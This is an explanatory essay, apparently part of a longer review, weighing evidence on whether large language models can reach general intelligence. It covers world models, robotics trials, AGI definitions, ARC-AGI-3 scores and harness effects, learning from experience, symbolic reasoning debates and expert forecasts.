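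A 2025 paper by Vafa, Chang and colleagues, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asks what a network assumes when it meets a new task. They trained a transformer on the orbits of planets in simulated solar systems, and it predicted future positions very accurately. They then trained it briefly on a related task, predicting the gravitational force on a planet, and searched for the simple formula that best matched its answers. By Newton's law, the force is proportional to

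m₁m₂/r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. The network's answers fitted a meaningless formula instead, and a different one for different sets of solar systems.

The researchers also gave three LLMs some forces as examples and asked them to predict others. The models' predictions didn't follow Newton's law either, though all three could surely have stated it. Evidently, a model can know a law from text and still not apply it to a table of numbers.

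Whether the orbit network failed depends on whether it was expected to find a law of force or only to predict positions. Predicting positions doesn't require such a law, since Kepler described the orbits accurately decades before Newton explained them, and the network's training did not reward it for finding one. JEPA also learns by prediction, so it too might predict well without finding the underlying law. LeCun uses planets to illustrate the value of a good representation, because their odd backward motion in the sky becomes simple once the Sun is at the centre. But nobody has yet shown that a JEPA would find the law of gravity, which this transformer did not.

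### Predicting the consequences of actions

In his Brown lecture, LeCun said that almost no current AI agents can predict the outcome of their actions. This is hard to reconcile with the evidence from software and formal puzzles. In Corrêa's test, Gemini 3.1 Pro outperformed the best conventional planner. A plan is valid only if each action leaves things in the state that the next one requires, so a model could hardly produce valid plans without keeping track of what its actions do, at least in its chain of thought.

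The long programming tasks in METR's measurements are weaker evidence, because an agent can often run its code instead of predicting the result. That works well when mistakes are easy to undo, but a robot needs to predict whether a glass will break before dropping it, because it can't undo the damage. GPT-6 Astra's results on *ExeWorldBench* suggest that even the newest models have trouble when actions have many physical consequences.

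LeCun's case is strongest in robotics. In his debate with Brown, The Decoder reports, he said that no robot could clear a dinner table or fill a dishwasher, though a ten-year-old can learn to do so almost immediately. Taken literally, his claim about robots was already doubtful. In 2025, the company Physical Intelligence showed robots tidying kitchens and bedrooms in homes they had not trained in. Their controller, π0.5, is a vision-language-action model built on a pretrained vision-language model. Figure, another robotics company, released a video that year of its humanoid robot loading a dishwasher. These company demonstrations show that robots can do such tasks, but not how often they fail.

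Results from independent trials are weaker. *VLA-JEPA* (2026) compares π0.5 and its predecessor π0 with a model that adds JEPA-style prediction to a vision-language-action model, using ten trials per task. Both π0.5 and the new model picked up a banana about half the time. When the task was to pick up a peach, π0 and π0.5 drove the arm into the shelf. The new model approached from a better angle and lifted the arm higher, but still didn't complete the task.

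After a failed grasp, π0 and π0.5 did not open the gripper and try again. This resembles a language model that writes "27 × 4 = 98" and continues without correcting the error. The researchers point out that the robot demonstrations contained no second attempts, whereas their own model had also trained on videos of people, who do try again. They argue that a robot mainly has to learn when to retry, which doesn't require learning more physics.

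Such hybrids also make the choice between LLMs and world models less clear-cut. *JEPA-VLA* (2026) fed V-JEPA 2's representations into a vision-language-action model, which raised its success rate by 7.4% on LIBERO, a standard set of simulated tasks. When a real robot had to put a bowl on a plate, the combined system beat the original with a fifth of the training demonstrations. Its language component came from text and its knowledge of motion largely from video, so its success supports LeCun's claim that video teaches things text doesn't, but not his claim that language models are a dead end.

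## Does general intelligence need abilities that language models lack?

Critics say that LLMs lack a grasp of the physical world, the ability to keep learning after training, and the ability to apply rules reliably. Whether general intelligence needs any of these depends on how the term is defined, and people who disagree about LLMs often use different definitions.

### Definitions and verdicts

According to Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*, the physicist Mark Gubrud introduced the term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) in 1997. Researchers have since defined it in several incompatible ways.

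*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) requires an AGI to match or exceed the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It divides intelligence into ten abilities worth ten points each, based on a theory that psychologists built from a century of test results. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, seven points for reasoning about new problems, and none for storing new long-term memories. A system that was perfect except that it could not store new long-term memories would score 90%, but would not count as AGI because the definition requires 100%.

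The list of abilities comes from research on people, so a company can't easily pass by choosing favourable tests. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that it is unclear whether a system may wait for a prompt before showing each ability.

Economic definitions of general intelligence are based on the paid work a system can do. OpenAI's charter describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This standard is higher than human intelligence in one respect, since no individual outperforms the specialists in most occupations, but lower in another, because it excludes everything that nobody pays for.

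François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI tests, objects to measuring intelligence by a list of skills. In 2019 he defined it as how efficiently a system learns new skills, given what it already knows and how much experience it gets. On this view, a model could have thousands of skills but little intelligence if it needed enormous amounts of training for each one. ARC Prize, the foundation he co-founded, defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

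LeCun rejects the word "general". In his conversation with Manyika, he said that evolution made people specialists, which is why a $30 gadget can beat them at chess. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), which LeCun co-wrote, argues that even Magnus Carlsen is good at chess only by human standards. It also cites the "no free lunch" theorem, which says that no learning method beats any other when averaged over all possible problems.

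Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, reply that LeCun confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, and that a brain could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real brains have limited time and memory, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. That is true, but most possible problems have no pattern to learn, and nobody needs to solve them. LeCun has no doubt that machines will one day match people in every domain, so his objection to the word "general" doesn't count against LLMs in particular.

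The least demanding definition comes from a 2026 comment in Nature by Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks. Johnson reports for the University of California that they require strong performance across many domains, comparable to an individual person's, but not perfection or mastery of every task.

| What AGI must do | Proposed by | Do LLMs qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| Match a well-educated adult on ten abilities | Hendrycks and colleagues | GPT-5 did not (57%) |
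| Outperform people at most valuable work | OpenAI | Not yet |
| Learn any skill as efficiently as a person | ARC Prize | On short puzzle games, yes; for most skills, unknown |
| Show broad competence like one person's | Chen, Belkin, Bergen and Danks | Yes, in their view |

### Learning an unfamiliar game

Chollet's definition is the easiest to turn into an experiment, and the results have changed very quickly. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a collection of small turn-based games on a 64 × 64 grid of coloured cells. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. The player has to discover the rules by pressing keys or clicking on cells, guess the goal, and then win increasingly difficult levels. The designers left out words, numbers and familiar symbols, and they keep most of the games private.

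Ten members of the public tried each game, and the designers kept a game only if at least two of them finished it. ARC Prize's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore means that some people can solve each game, though a typical person may not be able to solve them all.

A model's score on a level depends on how many actions it takes:

level score = min(1.15, h/a)²

Here a is the number of actions the model takes and h is the number a fairly good human player needed. If the human needed 10 and the model takes 100, it scores 1%. Later levels count for more, so the first of five levels is worth a fifteenth of the game's total. A model that finished only the first level of every game, using twice as many actions as the human, would score 1.7%.

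At the March 2026 release, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, did worse than that, scoring 0.50%. Newer models did no better at first. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. But in July, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16%, and in September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%. Astra also scored 99.9%, but in a different test set-up.

To play a game, a model needs a program called a harness to show it each screen and carry out its moves. ARC Prize's Standard harness gives every company's model the same simple interface, and the model has to choose what to write in its notes for later turns. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's own context-management tools to keep the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and to condense long conversations so that the model can keep using its earlier work. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's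 GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares the two harnesses at several levels of reasoning effort.

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The harness evidently matters more than the amount of reasoning. Even with reasoning turned off, Astra did far better with the Provider Adapter than at maximum effort without it. In July, OpenAI had already reported a similar effect in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), where retaining reasoning and condensing the conversation tripled its scores. Because the effect is so large, a fair comparison needs scores from the same harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that its own coverage had compared Astra's 99.9% with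 an older model's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness.

ARC Prize had good reason to distrust harnesses. In an early experiment, researchers studied a few of the public games and then built a harness that raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another. The researchers had supplied the strategy. OpenAI's context tools, by contrast, are general features that contain no advice about these games. People also remember their reasoning between moves, so 99.9% seems a reasonable measure of what the whole system can do, while 62.7% is the fairer number for comparing companies.

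With the Provider Adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the median successful human on 96% of levels. ARC Prize says it had expected people to remain more efficient than machines even after machines could finish the games. But the score counts only actions, so a model can think for any length of time between them without lowering its score. The 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 per game, whereas human players received about $13 per attempt plus $5 for each game they completed.

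Astra may also have practised on similar games. The designers believe that frontier models had already trained on large numbers of puzzles like those in the two earlier ARC tests, because Gemini 3 used the tests' colour code in its reasoning without being told it. A company could generate practice games for the third test too. Outsiders can't easily rule this out, but the designers deliberately made the private games unlike the public ones, so practice would have to teach a very general skill to help with them.

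ARC Prize doesn't call Astra an AGI. It said at launch that a perfect score wouldn't prove general intelligence, and it notes that the games are small, have fixed rules and clear endings, and contain little of the open-endedness of real life. Critics of such statements often cite the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who observed that people redefine "real intelligence" whenever a machine reaches the old standard. ARC Prize can fairly reply that it stated the limits of its test in advance. Its definition of general intelligence covers any skill a human can learn, and no collection of short games could confirm that a system meets it. But failure on such games would have been strong evidence against LLMs, and in March critics could still cite such a failure.

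### Can a model with fixed parameters learn from experience?

Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, thinks LLMs learn from the wrong source. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that they learn to imitate people by predicting what a person would write next, whereas an animal learns by trying something and seeing the result. Once a model is in use, nothing that happens to it changes how it will behave later.

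The last part is largely true of the network itself. Developers normally freeze a model's parameters before they release it, so answering questions doesn't change it. They could keep training it on its conversations, but networks that train on new material tend to lose older skills, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Users could also teach it falsehoods this way.

A frozen network can still learn within its context, and the best evidence of this comes from ARC-AGI-3. Astra's parameters didn't change while it played, yet it worked out the rules of games it had never seen. It used its own shorthand to note where objects were, what each control did and which moves to make next. This is learning from experience by any ordinary standard, although what Astra learned is lost unless someone saves the notes.

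Learning in context may not be enough for a job, however. Someone who reads and hears 20,000 words every working day takes in about five million words a year. A context of a million tokens would hold less than two months of that. Written notes can extend the context and work well for facts and procedures, but less well for skills that people can't put into words, such as recognising a bird by its song. Most of the ARC games take people only a few minutes, so they don't test whether a model can get better at a job over a year.

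A reader of the blog Daily Nous compared LLMs to people with severe amnesia, who can't form new memories but whom nobody would call unintelligent. The comparison counts against the claim that general intelligence requires lasting memory. The missing ability still matters, because a person with severe amnesia would find it very hard to learn a new profession.

Reinforcement learning is the best reply to the objection that language models learn by imitating people. When DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, the model wrote its own solutions and a program rewarded the correct ones, so it learned from the results of its own attempts. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver and Sutton praise AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that began with about 100,000 human proofs and then generated 100 million more by working with a proof checker. Its success suggests that imitation can be a useful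 start for learning from experience, as Patel also argued in reply to Sutton.

This kind of learning still stops when the developers release the model, and it needs a reward that a program can compute. *ARC-AGI-3* similarly says that reasoning models can automate a field if they know enough about it and get exact feedback. A teacher or a manager rarely gets such feedback. Sutton's argument is therefore good against a network that never learns after its release, but weaker against a system that keeps notes and retrains every few months on what happened.

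### Does reasoning need symbols?

Gary Marcus has argued since the 1990s that neural networks generalise poorly beyond examples like those in their training. He thinks they lack reliable operations on variables. A person who understands that x + 0 = x can apply it to a number that nobody has written down, while a network may have learned this only for familiar numbers. He favours hybrid systems that combine networks with explicit rules and symbols.

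In June 2025, he welcomed a paper by Apple researchers as strong support. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested reasoning models on four puzzles whose difficulty the researchers could raise step by step. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n discs takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves.

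Ordinary models did at least as well as reasoning models on easy puzzles. Reasoning models did better on puzzles of medium difficulty, and both kinds failed completely on hard ones. As the puzzles neared the difficulty at which the reasoning models failed, those models began to write less, although they had tokens left. Giving them the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi barely helped. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could solve a Hanoi puzzle that needed 31 moves but failed on a river-crossing puzzle that needed 11, which suggests that familiarity with the puzzle mattered more than the number of moves.

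Critics found serious faults in the design. Alex Lawsen, in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), pointed out that the river-crossing puzzles with six or more pairs of travellers had no solution, because the boat held only three people. The researchers had marked the models wrong for not solving them. He also argued that the longest Hanoi solutions wouldn't fit within the token limit, and showed that models could write a short program that printed the solution for 15 discs. (Lawsen listed Claude Opus as an author, and later said that the paper had begun as a joke and contained mistakes of its own.)

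The criticism about length is only partly right. If each move takes about ten tokens, a solution for 15 discs needs about 330,000 tokens, far more than the limit of 64,000. But ten discs need only 1,023 moves, or about 10,000 tokens, and the models were already failing at that size. A simpler explanation is that a small chance of error on each move adds up. A model that gets 99.9% of moves right would finish 1,023 of them without a mistake only 36% of the time, and one that gets 99% right would almost never do so.

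*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela and colleagues, 2025) repeated two of Apple's experiments with these objections in mind. The Tower of Hanoi result largely held up, since models still had trouble at around eight discs, even when they solved the puzzle in stages. But models succeeded on solvable river-crossing puzzles with more than 100 pairs, so Apple's river-crossing result did not hold up.

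Marcus accepts that many people also fail at eight discs, but replies that conventional software doesn't, and that an AGI ought to be at least as reliable as a program from decades ago. That is reasonable to want, but most definitions of general intelligence don't require it, because they use people as the standard. It also seems odd to forbid a model to write the program. When ARC Prize let Astra run code, it wrote a maze solver for one game, then added rules for combat and moving guards, and checked its predictions against what it saw. The resulting system combines a network with explicit symbols, as Marcus recommends, but the language model built the symbolic part.

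Newer evidence on unfamiliar tasks also weakens his case. GPT-4's failure at block-stacking puzzles with misleading names fits his theory, but Gemini 3.1 Pro still planned well when the names were meaningless. His criticism still applies to long calculations a model must do without tools, and to any use in which one error in a thousand is too many.

### A claimed proof of impossibility

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), Iris van Rooij and colleagues claim to prove that nobody can, in practice, create human-like intelligence by training a machine on data about human behaviour. The proof covers every method of learning from such data, so if it is correct, it would rule out energy-based models and JEPA as well as LLMs.

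Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer working under ideal conditions. She can draw as many examples as she has time for from a distribution that pairs situations with the things people might do in them. She must find a program below a certain size that behaves in a human-like way slightly more often than chance. Van Rooij and colleagues show that if an efficient method could do this for every distribution that some such program fits, it could also solve problems that nearly all theorists believe no efficient method can solve. The difficulty grows so fast with the complexity of the situations that faster computers wouldn't help much.

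Michael Guerzhoy's reply, *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable* (2024), objects to the words "for every distribution". The proof lets D be anything, including behaviour that follows a secret code designed to be unlearnable. Human behaviour is one distribution, or a small family of them, and may be much easier to learn than the worst case. To repair the proof, one would have to define "human-like" precisely enough to show that human behaviour is among the hard cases, and also show that no learning system starts with built-in tendencies suited to learning it.

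This objection seems decisive against the theorem as a claim about AGI. Similar worst-case results show that learning small circuits is intractable, yet neural networks still learn to recognise faces. Nobody has proved that human behaviour is easy to learn either, as a defender of the theorem could point out, so the question has to be answered by experiments.

### The case that it has already arrived

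Chen, Belkin, Bergen and Danks argue that today's LLMs already have general intelligence, in the sense that individual people do. They note that people judge one another's intelligence by behaviour alone. As Johnson summarises it, they describe three levels of evidence, from lowest to highest: ordinary literacy and conversation; expert performance, such as olympiad medals and doctoral-level problem-solving; and revolutionary scientific discovery. They think LLMs have reached the first two, and that nobody requires a person to reach the third to count as generally intelligent.

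They answer most objections by pointing to people who would fail the same test. They argue that false statements can't disqualify a machine because people have false memories, and that intelligence doesn't require movement because Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthetic speech. They respond to the objection that LLMs need far more data than children by arguing that a chess master who took ten years to reach a certain level plays as well as one who took a single year (quoted by a commenter on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*).

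The chess comparison shows where they disagree with Chollet, who considers the player who learned in one year the more intelligent of the two. The analogy works if intelligence is what someone can do now, but not if it is how readily they could learn something else. The ability to learn matters a great deal for a machine that will meet new tasks.

Several philosophers objected on Daily Nous. Daniel Story noticed that the comment informally defines general intelligence in human terms, as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can, but later dismisses the demand for a body as biased towards humans. If some of those tasks involve controlling movement, the definition already includes them. Another commenter, Will Conner, thought the reply about autonomy was too quick. Chen and colleagues say that an oracle that answered every question correctly would be intelligent even if it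 never acted on its own, but a critic who thinks general intelligence includes forming goals in new situations won't accept the example.

Tim Maudlin makes the more fundamental objection that behaviour doesn't define intelligence. He writes that a table listing a good reply to every possible conversation would pass any test by keyboard, but nobody would call it intelligent. Such a table couldn't physically exist, but his argument doesn't require it to. How a system produces its behaviour also matters, and people have no reason to assume that a machine produces it in the way they all share.

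Maudlin is probably right about the concept, but his example may not apply to LLMs. A table can't answer a question that isn't in it, whereas Astra won games that, barring a leak, weren't in its training data. In *AI and the human mind*, a letter to Nature, Vannacci (2026) similarly argues that the known mechanism of an LLM fully explains its behaviour, so the explanation doesn't need to include intelligence. But knowing that a network predicts tokens doesn't explain how it solves a particular problem, just as knowing that neurons fire doesn't explain how a person does. Bergen himself says that researchers have built capable systems without understanding why they succeeded.

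*Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, on Marcus's newsletter, raises the more practical objection that benchmarks measure particular abilities under controlled conditions, and that success on them doesn't amount to general intelligence. Astra's scores on two harnesses support this caution, since changing how the system kept its notes made the difference between a mediocre score and a perfect one. But the same caution applies to benchmark failures, including those in *The Illusion of Thinking*.

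### LLMs as one component

Many researchers take a position between these. They expect an LLM to be only part of a generally intelligent system, but they disagree about what to add. Bodnia wants to add energy-based models and world models, Kambhampati adds programs that check the LLM's output, and Marcus would add symbolic reasoning.

This view is plausible but hard to test, because what counts as part of a language model keeps changing. *ARC-AGI-3* gives the example of chain of thought, which began as a technique that outside researchers applied to GPT-3 and which OpenAI later trained into o1. The paper predicts that the best ideas from today's harnesses will also be built into models. If that happened with long-term memory, people would probably still call the result an LLM, and both sides could claim to have been right.

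### What researchers expect

The most-quoted survey comes from a 2025 report by a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). It asked 475 respondents, most of them academics, how likely "scaling up current AI approaches" was to produce AGI, and 76% answered "unlikely" or "very unlikely". The question was whether making current systems bigger would be enough, and it didn't mention LLMs, though critics often cite the result as a judgment on them. Someone who thought that LLMs needed only a good long-term memory could answer "very unlikely" and still expect the first AGI to be built around an LLM. The respondents also answered before ARC Prize had released any of ARC-AGI-3 and before most of today's reasoning models came out.

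The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its panel of experts in April and May 2026 and published the results in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming this happens, the median date was 2050 for the experts and 2047 for superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of prediction.

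Those dates and the claim that AGI is already here are based on very different definitions of AGI. The institute's definition requires a system to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every occupation that isn't mainly physical, a standard no human has ever met. The institute has also said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. The forecast covers only when AGI will arrive, so a panellist who answered 2050 might expect it to come from a language model, a world model or something not yet invented.
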